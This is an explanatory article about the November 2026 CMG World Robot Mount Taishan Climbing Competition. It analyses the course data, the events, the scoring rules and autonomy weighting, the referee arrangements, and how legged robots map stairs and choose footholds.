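# The November 2026 robot climbing competition on Mount Taishan's 3,100 stone steps

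## The event, the mountain path and the robots

The first CMG World Robot Mount Taishan Climbing Competition took place on Monday 2 November 2026 in Tai'an, in China's eastern Shandong province. Companies, universities and research institutes sent four-legged, humanoid, wheeled and tracked robots up a stone footpath that hikers normally use. Other competitors walked it in exoskeletons, powered frames that add force to the wearer's leg movements. Mount Taishan, which many English reports call Mount Tai, is one of the best-known mountains in China, and people have climbed its stairways for centuries.

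The longest course ran about 3.9 km from Hongmen, at the foot of the mountain, to Zhongtianmen, about halfway up. It had more than 3,100 steps and rose nearly 600 m. Several events used only part of it, and the official race for humanoids ended after just over 600 steps.

### Organisers and date

Three divisions of China Media Group (CMG), the state broadcaster, organised the competition jointly with the Tai'an city government, according to 央视新闻's *首届“CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛”启动* (2026), the launch notice from CMG's news service, CCTV News. The three were its new-media news centre, its Shandong bureau, and its centre for sports and youth programmes. CMG also showed the race live and supplied much of the reporting that other outlets repeated.

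The city also had a stake in the competition. In 闪电新闻's *这场机器人“野外求生”大赛，为什么选泰山？* (2026), CCTV's finance service counted more than 300 robotics and smart-equipment firms in Tai'an, with 58.7 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, and presented the climb as an initial screening of machines that might later win contracts in mountain inspection and rescue. 闪电新闻's *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛成果发布 部分场地将免费开放* (2026) reports that the city announced 28 signed industrial projects worth 3.95 billion yuan at a press conference on 10 November. The organisers' measurements of the path may still be correct, but it helps to know whether each figure comes from them, a competing company or a source with no stake in the event.

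The race happened four days later than planned. IT之家's *首届 CMG 世界机器人登泰山大赛定档 10 月 29 日，参赛“选手”将挑战真实登山盘道* (2026), a technology site's report of the announcement on 10 September, gave the date as 29 October. By 26 October, when the qualifying round began, Global Times' *Inaugural CMG World Robot Mount Tai Competition enters qualifying phase* (2026) gave it as 2 November. It is unclear why the organisers moved the race. Rain fell on the qualifying runs, according to the captions in 新浪网's *山东泰安：首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛排位赛* (2026), but it probably didn't cause the delay. The September plan put the qualifying round in the week before the race, and 26 October is exactly a week before 2 November, so the organisers had probably settled on the new date before the qualifying round began.

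### What "nearly 90" counts

Nearly every report gives the size of the field as "nearly 90", and the Chinese reports specify teams. One example is *古老石阶邂逅前沿科技 首届世界机器人登泰山大赛举行* (滕 and 张, 2026), a race-day story from Xinhua, the state news agency. The city later counted 89 teams from 12 provinces and province-level cities, so the field was Chinese despite the "World" in the competition's name. *Robots take on Mount Tai's steep steps* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the teams included people in exoskeletons.

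English-language reports sometimes counted teams as robots. *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* (Thompson, 2026), for example, reported nearly 90 robots. But an exoskeleton team brings a person wearing a frame rather than a machine that walks by itself, and other teams brought several machines. The Shandong company Yobotics came with three models, according to *Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities* (Zhang, 2026). The number of robots on the path may therefore have been higher or lower than the number of teams, which was 89.

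The city also announced an overall finishing rate of 86.5%. This matches 77 finishers out of 89, so the rate probably also counts teams, across all events and course lengths. It is not a reliable measure of the share of robots that climbed 3,100 steps.

### The path from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen

From Hongmen ("red gate"), the path passes Wanxianlou, a gate tower, and then Doumu Palace, a temple complex where the official humanoid race finished. It continues past the Jingshiyu inscriptions and through Baidong to Hutian Pavilion. The last stretch climbs by Huimaling (roughly "the ridge where horses turn back") to Zhongtianmen ("middle gate to heaven"). More than a hundred cliff inscriptions and historic remains line the route.

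Its published length has varied. The launch notice in July had about 4.5 km, the September announcement 3.8 km and the race-week reports 3.9 km, all for a path between the same two named places. The last figure is the one that goes with the courses the robots actually ran. The day before the race, in 央视新闻's *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛明日开赛* (2026), CCTV News listed the length and step count of each course. Since three of the courses started at Hongmen and stopped at different landmarks, simple subtraction gives a rough idea of where the steps are:

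| Stretch | Length | Steps | Steps per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongmen to Doumu Palace | 1.6 km | about 600 | about 38 |
| Doumu Palace to Hutian Pavilion | 1.7 km | about 1,500 | about 88 |
| Hutian Pavilion to Zhongtianmen | 0.6 km | about 1,000 | about 167 |

The official counts are all rounded ("more than 600", "more than 2,100"), so the last column is approximate. Even so, steps are more than four times as dense at the end as at the beginning, and about a third of them lie in the final 600 m. A robot on the full course reaches the densest stairs after climbing about 2,100 steps.

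The path rises 600 m over 3.9 km, an average gradient of about 15%, or roughly 9 degrees. This is gentle for a staircase because the average includes the paved ground between flights. The path averages one step every 1.26 m, compared with about one every 60 cm above Hutian Pavilion.

Dividing the same 600 m by 3,100 steps gives about 19 cm per step. This is an upper estimate because the rise is "nearly" 600 m, there are "more than" 3,100 steps, and some of the rise comes from sloping paving.

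Li Feng, a deputy director of the Mount Taishan scenic area, told 张, 滕 and 邵 (2026, *跑赢人类后，机器人为啥还要去泰山“修炼”*) that a 2.6 km stretch rising about 400 m was the harder part of the climb. Yet its average gradient is about 15%, the same as the whole route's. Rounding may hide a real difference in slope, as the September description of a gentle first half and a steeper second half would suggest, or the difficulty may lie more in the stairs themselves than in the gradient. It is hard to tell without a surveyed height profile. The steepest part, a series of flights called Shi'er Lianpan ("twelve linked bends"), rises 92 m, according to CCTV News, which would be almost 500 steps at 19 cm each.

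The steps on Mount Taishan average 19 cm in height, like the stairs in many houses, but they are uneven, so a robot cannot climb them by repeating one movement. Chen Lin, a navigation engineer on one of the quadruped teams, told Zhang that the steps varied in height and width, with sections of cobblestones in between. Some treads were barely wide enough for half an adult foot, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Zhou Tong, a deputy general manager of Yobotics, described alternating flagstones, steps and steep slopes, with some stretches both winding and narrow. The stone becomes slippery when it rains.

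The robots in this competition climbed about half the mountain, finishing at Zhongtianmen, where the stairway continues towards the summit. 快科技's *43分41秒登顶！首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛足式竞速冠军出炉* (2026) correctly places the finish at Zhongtianmen in its text, but its headline includes the word 登顶, "reached the top".

### Why legs suit stairs

There were a few types of entrants. Quadruped robots, popularly called robot dogs, walk on four legs, and Chinese reports usually call their events "legged robot" events. Humanoid robots walk on two legs and have a roughly human body. A separate challenge was open to nearly everything else, including wheeled, tracked and spherical machines, and a Xinhua photographer took a picture of a tracked robot on the steps on race day. Hybrids with both wheels and legs also appeared in the qualifying round. Combining the two makes some sense on this path, because the lower part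 has a good deal of paving between flights of steps.

The trouble with a plain wheel on stairs is a matter of leverage. Suppose something pushes a wheel of radius *r* against a vertical step of height *h*. To get up, the wheel must pivot about the edge of the step. The push acts at the axle, which is only *r* − *h* above that edge, while the weight *W* on the wheel resists with a lever arm of √(2*rh* − *h*²). The push *F* therefore has to reach

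*F* = *W* √(2*rh* − *h*²) / (*r* − *h*)

and this grows without limit as the step gets close to the height of the axle. Take a wheel 50 cm across and a 19 cm step: *F* comes to about four times the weight on the wheel. A motor in the wheel helps, because the tyre can then pull on the edge, but only as far as its grip on the stone allows. Tracks do better. A track long enough to rest on several edges at once can treat the staircase more or less as a ramp, though a long machine is awkward in a narrow bend.

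A leg avoids the problem by lifting the foot over the edge and setting it down on the tread, so it needs only a usable foothold for each step. *机器人登泰山* (煦烽科技C位, 2026), an analysis on the business site Huxiu, notes that a quadruped has a lower centre of gravity and more points of support than a humanoid, which has to control its balance much more finely. This partly explains why the organisers gave the quadrupeds the whole path and the humanoids the gentlest part of it.

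### Who entered which robot

Company, team and robot often have different names, and the reports use them interchangeably. The clearest case is the quadruped that won the speed race, an A2 made by Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou. The team Beijing Lingyi, which Zhang identified as a wholly owned Unitree subsidiary, ran it. 凤凰网's *机器人登泰山很能打，也很费“后勤”* (2026) calls the same machine 星际猎影, and 快科技 called it B01.

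The humanoid winner was the team Zhishen Lingyue, with the Yinyi NE01 robot. The company behind them, Zhishen Technology, appears in English as GENISOM AI. The two names can be connected through Li Jinxiang, a marketing manager whom Xinhua quoted under the Chinese company name in one story and the English one in another.

| Team | Company | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Lingyi | Unitree Robotics, through its subsidiary Beijing Lingyi Technology | A2, quadruped |
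| Zhishen Lingyue | GENISOM AI (Zhishen Technology) | NE01, humanoid |
| UNIUBI AI | Universal Ubiquitous AI | Cyvet, quadruped |
| Yobotics | Shandong Yobotics Intelligent Robot | E1, humanoid; also brought the quadrupeds Y30 and E15 |
| Lingsi | Lingsi Intelligent | D50, quadruped |
| Shanghai Gaoyi | Shanghai Gaoyi Technology, with Unitree's robots | A2 and B2, quadrupeds |
| Yongda Zhicheng | Yongda Zhicheng, with a Unitree robot it had modified | G1 developer version, humanoid |

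Universities entered too, among them Shandong University.

The robots varied a good deal in size. Cyvet, whose Chinese name is Lingmao, weighs 15 kg and was the smallest quadruped in the competition. Its maker told 程 (2026), in *最小参赛机器人征战泰山！宇泛“灵猫”自主竞速排位赛第一*, that the robot's rivals weighed 40 to 65 kg. A 19 cm step is a much bigger obstacle for such a small robot because its legs are shorter. The Yobotics E1, which ran under the name Walker Taishan, is also small for a humanoid, at 1.38 m and 39 kg.

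The last two rows of the table matter for reading the results because a Unitree robot on the path was not necessarily Unitree's entry. *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛收官，宇树科技斩获1金2银* (杨, 2026) reports that the company itself sent only the A2 and the B2, for the two quadruped events. Many independent teams entered Unitree robots they had modified, including the G1 that Yongda Zhicheng ran. How such a robot performs depends on both Unitree's hardware and the team's changes, and a race result alone does not show how much each contributed.

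## The five events and how they were scored

The competition had four official events and an all-terrain challenge that was mainly a showcase. The quadruped and humanoid races tested whether a robot could keep moving over a long stretch of mixed mountain ground. In the other two official events, quadrupeds carried goods up the mountain and people climbed in exoskeletons.

### Courses and tasks

The quadruped race used the full course from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen. The humanoid race had two segments. The official segment ended at Doumu Palace, and teams that got that far could continue on a harder challenge segment to Hutian Pavilion, about 1,000 steps below Zhongtianmen. The challenge segment had its own award, which 滕 and 张 give as 勇闯巅峰奖, roughly "braving the summit".

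In the cargo race, quadrupeds carried supplies up to Hutian Pavilion, as the mountain's porters do. Each robot had to carry as much as it weighed, according to 央视新闻's *3100级台阶极限竞速 五大“门派”机器人登泰山有多硬核* (2026). The load included watermelons and eggs, and damage lowered a robot's score. The robots also had to load and unload at several task points along the way.

Reports disagree about how far the cargo robots went. Xinhua's *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots* (2026) reports that robot dogs carried eggs and noodles along the 3.9 km route with 3,100 steps. But Xinhua's Chinese race report gives 3.3 km and 2,100 steps, as do the organisers, and 张, 滕 and 邵 place the cargo finish at Hutian Pavilion. The English story probably treats the two quadruped events as one.

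The exoskeleton event also used the full course. It tested how much the frame lightened the climb, whether the battery lasted and whether the frame became uncomfortable after long wear. It is unclear how the organisers turned this into a ranking. Comfort is hard to measure by time, and 滕 and 张 name winners for the other three official events but not this one.

In the all-terrain challenge, speed mattered less than crossing difficult ground, according to *第1回世界ロボット泰山登山大会が開催 ロボットが5カテゴリーで対決* (人民網日本語版 [People's Daily Online, Japanese edition], 2026). The article describes machines that switch between wheels and tracks on slopes, loose rock and narrow paths, and suggests that they could scout ahead in a mountain emergency.

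### How the courses changed after September

The organisers changed the courses after first announcing them. 央视新闻 published the original plan in September and the final courses the day before the race. All the step counts below are minimums, because the organisers gave them as "more than" a round number.

| Event | September plan | November course |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped race | Wanxianlou to Zhongtianmen: 3.2 km, 2,800 steps | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen: 3.9 km, 3,100 steps |
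| Humanoid race, official segment | Wanxianlou to Hutian Pavilion: 2.6 km, 1,800 steps | Hongmen to Doumu Palace: 1.6 km, 600 steps |
| Humanoid race, challenge segment | Hutian Pavilion to Zhongtianmen: 0.6 km, 1,000 steps | Doumu Palace to Hutian Pavilion: about 1.7 km, 1,500 steps (by subtraction) |
| Quadruped cargo race | Wanxianlou to Hutian Pavilion: 2.6 km, 1,800 steps, five task points | Hongmen to Hutian Pavilion: 3.3 km, 2,100 steps |
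| Exoskeleton event | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen: 3.8 km, 3,100 steps | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen: 3.9 km, 3,100 steps |
| All-terrain challenge | Wanxianlou to Zhongtianmen: 3.2 km, 2,800 steps | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen: 3.9 km, 3,100 steps |

Most of the differences come from moving the start down from Wanxianlou to Hongmen. This added about 0.7 km and 300 steps to the quadruped race, the cargo race and the all-terrain challenge, whose finishes did not move. The quadruped race became 22% longer but has only 11% more steps, because the added stretch is relatively gentle.

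The humanoid race changed much more because its finish moved down as well. About 300 of the 600 steps in the new official segment lie below Wanxianlou, so they weren't part of the September course. Only about 300 of the original 1,800 steps were still compulsory. The other 1,500 became the optional challenge, and the 1,000 steps above Hutian Pavilion, the densest on the path, were no longer part of the humanoid event.

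A humanoid that completed both segments in November therefore climbed the full course of the official September race, plus the easy stretch from Hongmen. One that stopped at Doumu Palace had climbed about a third as many steps as the organisers first asked for, and half of those were on ground outside the first plan.

央视新闻 gave no reason for the changes when it listed the new courses. Practice on the path may have convinced the organisers that 1,800 steps were too many for most humanoids, and they may also have wanted a common starting point to make the day easier to run and broadcast, but both explanations are guesses. It is also unclear when the courses changed. 快科技 still printed the September courses for both races on 26 October, a week before the event, but it may have copied them from the earlier announcement.

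### Practice, qualifying and the staggered start

The September plan allowed teams to practise on the path from the middle of that month. They would book runs in batches, then hold joint testing and a qualifying round in the final week. The rainy round that began on 26 October also let the organisers test their support arrangements before the race.

Reports named two different winners of the qualifying round. 快科技 reported that a robot dog from GENISOM AI won the quadruped group by reaching Zhongtianmen in about an hour. 煦烽科技C位 reported that UNIUBI AI's small Cyvet finished first in "autonomous" racing, and Cyvet's team stressed that the robot used neither remote control nor a replacement battery. These reports can both be true if the organisers ranked autonomous runs separately at this stage.

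The qualifying results then helped set the starting order. GENISOM AI's marketing manager, Li Jinxiang, told 张, 滕 and 邵 that the company's cargo robot started second because it had ranked second.

In the quadruped race, the robots started two minutes apart. *世界机器人登泰山大赛* (2026), by Jimu News (极目新闻), reports that some robots overtook others on the path and that operators jogged to keep up. Because the starts were staggered, the finishing order could differ from the order of the robots' times. If the robot that starts in position *n* takes *T* minutes, it arrives 2(*n* − 1) + *T* minutes after the first start. A robot that catches the one directly ahead has gained two minutes on it.

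In the cargo race, GENISOM AI's robot overtook the first starter and crossed the line first, yet the Lingsi team won. According to Xinhua's English story, the cargo robots also left at two-minute intervals. If so, a robot starting tenth would have set off 16 minutes after GENISOM AI's and could have arrived 15 minutes behind it with a better time. Deductions for damaged goods could also have changed the order. It is hard to tell which decided the result, because the organisers announced a winning time but described the penalty for damage in points.

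### Why the referees stopped following the robots

The organisers first planned to have one referee follow each robot all the way up, but in the qualifying round many referees were slower than the robots. Su Qingwei, the chief referee, said in Sing Tao Daily's (星島日報) *機械人登泰山大賽臨時改設固定檢查點 裁判體能不支促賽制調整* (2026) that referees have limited stamina, while a robot can speed on after a battery change.

The organisers instead stationed a referee every 50 to 60 m, with extra ones at blind bends and higher up the path. Each referee recorded how the robot passed the post and followed it for a short distance. At that spacing, the full course needs 65 to 78 posts, plus the extra ones. This may have taken more people than the original plan, but no referee had to follow a robot uphill for 600 m.

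The new system was probably in place before the first start on 2 November. Su says the decision to switch came after the preliminary runs, and the interviewer in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨机器人“登泰山”，产业如何再登高？* (2026) also called it a change to the format of the final. 人民網日本語版 says the switch happened partway through, which could mean during the race.

In the same interview Zhang Guoteng, a professor at Shandong University whose team took part, said the change reflected how fast the technology had advanced in the past year or two. He is probably partly right, since ordinary walkers need 1.5 to 2 hours for the climb and the fastest qualifier took about one hour. But a referee may also have had to make the climb several times in a day, and a fit person who can keep pace with a robot once may not be able to do it again an hour later.

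Fixed posts also changed what the referees could see. A robot climbing at about 1.5 m a second, roughly the winner's pace, goes from one post to the next in 35 to 40 seconds. A referee would almost certainly notice someone lifting the robot in that time. Steering is much harder to spot, because an operator holding a remote control looks much the same whether or not they are using it. This is a problem because the robot's degree of autonomy affects the result.

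### Time penalties

煦烽科技C位 reported that a team could receive a time penalty of 50 or 100 seconds if its staff helped the robot by hand or carried it, or if the robot ran off the course. But Su said teams could not help a robot by hand at all during the race. He said the organisers would add time, depending on severity, if an uncontrolled robot left the course or endangered visitors.

These accounts are compatible if the organisers enforced the ban through the time penalty. They would conflict only if the ban meant disqualification, which neither mentions. "Any manual help" also can't have covered everything people did to the robots, because Su himself spoke of battery changes as a normal part of the race.

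The penalties were fairly mild. At the winner's pace, a robot would cover about 80 m of path in 50 seconds and about 155 m in 100 seconds. If a robot fell in an awkward bend and needed three minutes to free itself, its team would do better to lift it out and take the 100-second penalty. Repeated penalties would add up, assuming the referees penalized each incident separately.

The two-minute penalty reported for the quadruped champion doesn't fit this scale, because penalties of 50 and 100 seconds can't add up to 120 seconds. According to 煦烽科技C位, which cites public reports, the winning time of 43 minutes 41 seconds included the penalty, so the robot was moving for 41 minutes 41 seconds.

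There are a few ways this could have happened:

- Someone may have rounded 100 seconds up to two minutes. The robot would then have been moving for 42 minutes 1 second.
- The scale may have included other amounts. Su said only that penalties depended on severity, without giving any figures.
- The two minutes may not have been a penalty at all. They equal the gap between starts, so a reporter may have mistaken a later starting time for one.

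None of this affects the official time of 43 minutes 41 seconds. The time of 41 minutes 41 seconds is less reliable because it depends on subtracting a two-minute penalty that is not possible under the reported scale.

### The weight given to autonomy

The quadruped race also rewarded autonomy. 央视新闻 explained the day after the race that the more autonomous a robot was, the lower the weight on its time, so the first robot across the line would not necessarily win. 央视新闻 described this rule only for the quadruped race. According to 张, 滕 and 邵, many of the humanoids still needed someone to control them, but it is unclear whether this counted against them in the scoring.

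央视新闻 gave neither the weights nor the method for measuring autonomy. The teams presumably had fuller rules. The principle is easy to show with invented numbers, though. Suppose that a robot's score is

*S* = *w* × *T* + *P*

where *T* is its time on the course, *P* is the sum of its penalties and *w* is the autonomy weight. The lowest score wins. Let *w* be 1 for a robot that a person steers and 0.8 for one that navigates by itself, and assume that neither has a penalty:

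| Robot | Time | Invented weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 45 min | 1.0 | 45 min |
| Autonomous | 50 min | 0.8 | 40 min |

The autonomous robot takes five minutes longer but wins by five minutes once its time is discounted. It would have won with any time under 56 minutes 15 seconds (45 minutes divided by 0.8). With a weight of 0.9 the two robots would tie, and with 0.95 the autonomous one would have to finish in less than 47 minutes 22 seconds to win.

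A close result could also depend on whether the organisers applied the weight before or after adding penalties. If the autonomous robot in the example received a 100-second penalty, its score would be 41 minutes 40 seconds if they added the penalty after weighting, or 41 minutes 20 seconds if they added it before.

The other is how they treated a robot that was autonomous for most of the way. If there were only two classes, a single touch of the remote control would raise the 50-minute robot's weight from 0.8 to 1 and add ten minutes to its weighted time, six times the heavier penalty for being carried. If the weight rose in proportion to the time spent steering, one minute of steering would add about 12 seconds. An operator whose robot was heading for a wall would therefore have good reason to hesitate before taking control under the two-class rule, but almost none under the proportional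 one.

The champion's reported times are a small clue to the actual rule. If 43 minutes 41 seconds is 41 minutes 41 seconds plus a penalty, it includes no discount. In that case, either the winner received no discount, or the published times are unweighted and the organisers ranked the robots by separate scores. If the official time did include a discount, the robot must have spent more than 41 minutes 41 seconds on the path.

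Other Chinese robot competitions have handled this more openly. The organising committee of the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing published its first set of rules, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会, 2025), on the event's website. At the second Games, in August 2026, most track races required full autonomy after an operator gave the command to start, according to the Beijing News article *解码机器人赛跑* (新京报, 2026). This rule makes weighting unnecessary, because every robot runs under the same conditions and the fastest one wins. It also excludes robots that still need steering, which would have ruled out many of the humanoids on Mount Taishan.

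## Mapping the path and detecting each step

A robot that climbs on its own has to track its position on the path and find a place for its next foot. Foot placement needs much more precision. On a path a few metres wide, a robot's position estimate can be off by 20 cm and the robot will stay on course, but the same error on a narrow step would put its foot in mid-air. Robots therefore commonly use a large map of the whole route and a small, detailed map of the ground around their feet that they keep rebuilding as they move.

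Before the race, 央视新闻 described mapping as the first skill that both quadrupeds and humanoids needed. 煦烽科技C位 reported that several teams mapped the route in advance with lidar and cameras, and combined the map with live readings during the climb. Under 央视新闻's September plan, they had about seven weeks to map the route.

### Surveying the path with lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser light. Many sensors send out a short pulse and time its reflection:

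*d* = *ct* / 2

Here *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light and *t* the pulse's round-trip time. A stone 3 m away returns the pulse after about 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). To tell that stone from one a centimetre further away, the sensor has to detect a time difference of less than 0.07 nanoseconds. Other lidars compare the outgoing and returning light waves instead of timing a pulse.

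Lenovo's *LiDAR Services*, the documentation for a robot's sensing software, gives a range of 0.1 to 100 m for the Livox Mid-360, a small lidar. Each reading combines a beam's direction with the measured distance to locate one point in three-dimensional space, and the points together form a point cloud. A lidar that records 200,000 points a second would collect over 500 million in 43 minutes 41 seconds, the winning quadruped's time. To keep the map manageable, the software typically divides space into small cubes and keeps one point for each.

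Each scan records distances from the sensor, which has moved by the time of the next scan. To join the two, the software has to work out how far the sensor moved and turned. It pairs each point *p* in the new scan with the nearest point *q* in the map so far, then looks for the rotation *R* and shift *s* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ |*Rp* + *s* − *q*|²

It then pairs the points again and repeats the calculation until the fit stops improving. Engineers call the whole process SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) because the robot needs a map to find its position and needs its position to extend the map.

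Small matching errors add up, and a total error of 0.5% of the distance travelled would come to about 20 m by Zhongtianmen. The usual remedy is to return to a place already on the map, measure the mismatch and spread the correction over the whole loop. The mountain path has no loop, but a survey team can get much the same benefit by scanning again on the way down.

Some map distortion is harmless in a race. A robot that locates itself by comparing its surroundings with the map needs each short stretch to be accurate, but it matters much less if the map puts Zhongtianmen 20 m from its true location.

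### Finding a position and choosing a route

On race day, a robot with a stored map can match its live scans to that map in the same way. The first match starts from the known starting point at Hongmen, and each later match starts from the last known position. Satellite navigation can provide a rough check, but ordinary receivers are only accurate to a few metres in the open and are less accurate under trees.

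On a flight of identical steps, a scan fits the map almost as well when shifted by one step, so the robot may place itself a step too high or too low. This error is probably less likely on Mount Taishan than on a modern staircase, because the uneven steps that make footing difficult also make parts of a flight look different from one another. The walls and trees beside the path also help the robot locate itself.

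Once the robot knows its position, it can plan a route. In *面向激光SLAM的自主导航方法*, 陈, 陈 and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to divide this work in a mobile robot intended for forests. A global planner finds a route across the stored map, and a local planner adjusts the next stretch. They tested the system in simulation and on a real robot.

A typical global planner assigns each patch of ground a penalty and looks for the route with the lowest total. It adds little between Hongmen and Zhongtianmen, where the existing path sets the route. The remaining choices are smaller, such as which side of a staircase to climb or how wide to take a bend, and the local planner may have to change them within a second.

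张, 滕 and 邵 saw some robots hit the rock wall on the mountain. A poor position estimate could have caused this, but so could a slip or an operator steering too late.

### What a map made in advance leaves out

A stored map can show a bend or a steep flight long before the robot's sensors detect it, so the robot can slow down and line itself up with the stairs in time. This is especially useful for a quadruped, whose sensors are low. From the foot of a flight with 19 cm steps, a sensor 50 cm above the ground can see the tops of only the first two treads, because the third is 57 cm up. If steps come every 60 cm, as they do on average above Hutian Pavilion, a robot moving at 1.5 m a second covers those two steps in 0.8 seconds.

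But the map only describes the path on the day of the survey. Chen Xiyun, a marketing manager at Unitree, told Xinhua that crowds of tourists and rain-slicked steps were part of the difficulty. A stored map doesn't usefully show either of these, or new obstacles such as a fallen branch or a bag someone has put down.

The referees took up their fixed posts only after qualifying, so an earlier map would not have included them. Other robots and their jogging operators were also on the path. A robot therefore has to compare its live scan with the map and treat anything new as a possible obstacle.

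In *Real-Time Mapping and Planning Intelligent Paths using Optical LiDAR and Quadruped Robot*, Chang, Hung and colleagues (2026) equipped a quadruped to map its surroundings and plan its path while moving. They chose lidar partly because depth cameras, which record a distance for each part of an image, often have a narrow field of view. A robot with such a system can cope with an unknown path, but it can't detect what is around the next bend.

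### From distance readings to footholds

Zhou Tong of Yobotics told 张, 滕 and 邵 that a robot on the mountain has to work out at every step how high the stair is and whether the landing surface is wide enough. A point cloud contains this information in an awkward form, so the points near the robot are often converted into a height grid, which divides the ground into squares and records one height for each.

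A grid that covers 3 m by 3 m with 3 cm squares has 10,000 heights. One row of it, running up the stairs, might look like this (in centimetres):

0, 0, 0, 19, 19, 18, 19, 19, 19, 38, 38

The jumps from 0 to 19 and from 19 to 38 are the vertical faces of two steps. The six heights between them are nearly equal, so the tread is about 18 cm deep. The single height of 18 could be a worn patch or a measuring error.

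The software refines each height estimate by combining readings, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Suppose an old reading gives 19 cm with a typical error of 2 cm, and a closer one gives 21 cm with an error of 1 cm. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the error, so the weights here are 0.25 and 1. The new estimate is (0.25 × 19 + 1 × 21) / 1.25 = 20.6 cm, with an error of about 0.9 cm.

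A grid with one height per square cannot represent both the ground under a gateway and the stone above it. If the software records the arch as the height of the ground, the map shows the opening as a wall. The software can avoid this by ignoring points above the robot's head or by storing several layers. IEEE RAS's *Robot Navigates Tough Terrain With New 3D Mapping Technique* describes a layered map from researchers in Hong Kong that allows a quadruped to crawl under obstacles as well as leap over them.

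The robot then has to compare possible footholds. One way is to give each a penalty score:

*C* = *a*/10 + *r* + 5/*e* + *m*/5

In this invented example, *a* is the slope in degrees, *r* is the roughness in centimetres, and *e* is the distance to the nearest edge in centimetres. *m* is the distance in centimetres that the foot would have to move from its normal landing point. The robot chooses the landing point with the lowest score.

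| Foothold | Slope | Roughness | Distance to edge | Extra movement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front lip of the tread | 2° | 0.2 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm | 2.9 |
| Dry stone in the middle | 3° | 0.3 cm | 9 cm | 7 cm | 2.6 |
| Worn hollow | 12° | 1.0 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm | 4.8 |
| Puddle | 0° | 0 cm | 9 cm | 5 cm | 1.6 |

The formula correctly ranks the middle of the tread above the lip, even though the foot has to move further. But it ranks the puddle highest, because still water is flat and the grid doesn't record how slippery a surface is or how deep the water might be. The robot needs a camera that can recognise water, or it has to detect the water when its foot lands.

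Some robots instead feed the height grid straight into the controller, the program that moves the legs. The controller learns where to step without producing a separate list of candidate footholds.

### How much room an 18 cm tread leaves

Li Zhongzheng, a student on the Shandong University team, gave a rare measurement of the path in 央视新闻's *赛前打磨调试 赛中及时优化 看机器人泰山“闯关”记* (2026). He said a very steep stretch near the start was only 18 or 19 cm at its narrowest. The robot needed two attempts to climb it but did not fall. Li did not say which dimension he was describing, but he probably meant the depth of a tread from front to back, and the calculation below assumes so.

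For a tread of depth *D* and a foot that touches *L* centimetres of it, the largest error that keeps the whole foot on the stone is

(*D* − *L*) / 2

if the robot aims for the middle. Take a quadruped with a rounded foot that touches 5 cm of ground. It can be off by 6.5 cm in either direction on an 18 cm tread, or 7 cm on a 19 cm one. A humanoid with a foot 20 cm long can't fit it on either tread. Even with perfect aim, 1 or 2 cm would hang over the edge, so it would have to accept the overhang or turn its foot sideways.

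Errors in the height grid, the robot's estimate of its body position and the leg movement all affect where the quadruped's foot lands. If these errors are typically 1.5 cm, 1 cm and 1 cm respectively, and are independent, the combined error is √(1.5² + 1² + 1²), or about 2 cm. If they also follow a bell curve, about 1 foot placement in 870 would miss by more than 6.5 cm.

If poor visibility raises the grid's error from 1.5 to 2.6 cm, the combined error rises to about 3 cm, and roughly 1 placement in 33 misses. A flight of 25 such steps takes 100 placements if all four feet land on each step. The robot would probably climb it without a miss at the smaller error, but should expect about three misses at the larger one. A miss need not cause a fall, since a foot that is partly on the stone may hold, and the robot can retry the placement if a foot hits the next step.

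In Science and Technology Daily's *机器人登泰山“中暑”暴露哪些短板* (2026), Zhang Weimin, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who also chairs a robotics company, says the stumbles and frequent stops on the mountain showed poor coordination between sensing, foothold planning, contact forces and balance. This fits the calculation, in which the grid accounts for only part of the error. A better sensor would help, but a robot with an accurate map can still miss the step if its body sways or its leg lands late.

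### Why some humanoids had cameras on their chests

A camera in a humanoid's head can see further along the path but may miss the ground just in front of the feet. 央视新闻 reported that quite a few robots in the competition had their cameras moved to the chest for this reason.

A small humanoid about 1.4 m tall illustrates the trade-off. Its head camera might be 1.3 m above the ground and its chest camera 0.9 m, with both able to see down to 60° below the horizontal. The nearest visible point on level ground, found by dividing the camera's height by tan 60°, would then be about 0.75 m ahead of the head camera and 0.52 m ahead of the chest camera.

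Distance also affects accuracy. A stereo depth camera finds the same detail in the images from two lenses and calculates its distance from the shift between them. An error of *δ* pixels in that shift causes a distance error of about

*Z*²*δ* / (*fB*)

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels and *B* the gap between the lenses. The error grows with the square of the distance. The table uses a 5 cm gap, a focal length of 600 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel.

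| | Head camera | Chest camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest visible ground | 75 cm | 52 cm |
| 19 cm treads visible from the foot of a flight | 6 | 4 |
| Stereo error at the nearest visible point | 1.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Shift at that point if the robot misjudges its tilt by 1° | 2.6 cm | 1.8 cm |

The chest camera shows two fewer treads ahead but halves the stereo error near the feet. This is a sensible trade-off for a robot that struggles with its next step, particularly if it has a stored map of the route further ahead.

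In this example, the nearest half-metre of level ground is still hidden from a chest camera, although 央视新闻 says that such a camera removes the blind spot. The robot has to store the heights it recorded a moment earlier and track its own movement since then. A team could also tilt the head camera down, which loses the view ahead, or fit a second one, which adds weight and computing work.

### How rain and movement spoil the readings

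In the rainy qualifying round, as 煦烽科技C位 notes, reflections from standing water made sensing harder, on top of the poor grip.

Dry stone scatters laser light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor. Still water acts more like a mirror. A beam that strikes a puddle at a shallow angle may bounce away and not return, which leaves a gap in the grid. It may also bounce up to a branch and return by the same route. The lidar calculates each point as if the beam had travelled in a straight line, so a branch 3 m above the puddle appears as a point 3 m below it. Software can discard points far below the surrounding ground, but this doesn't reveal what is under the water.

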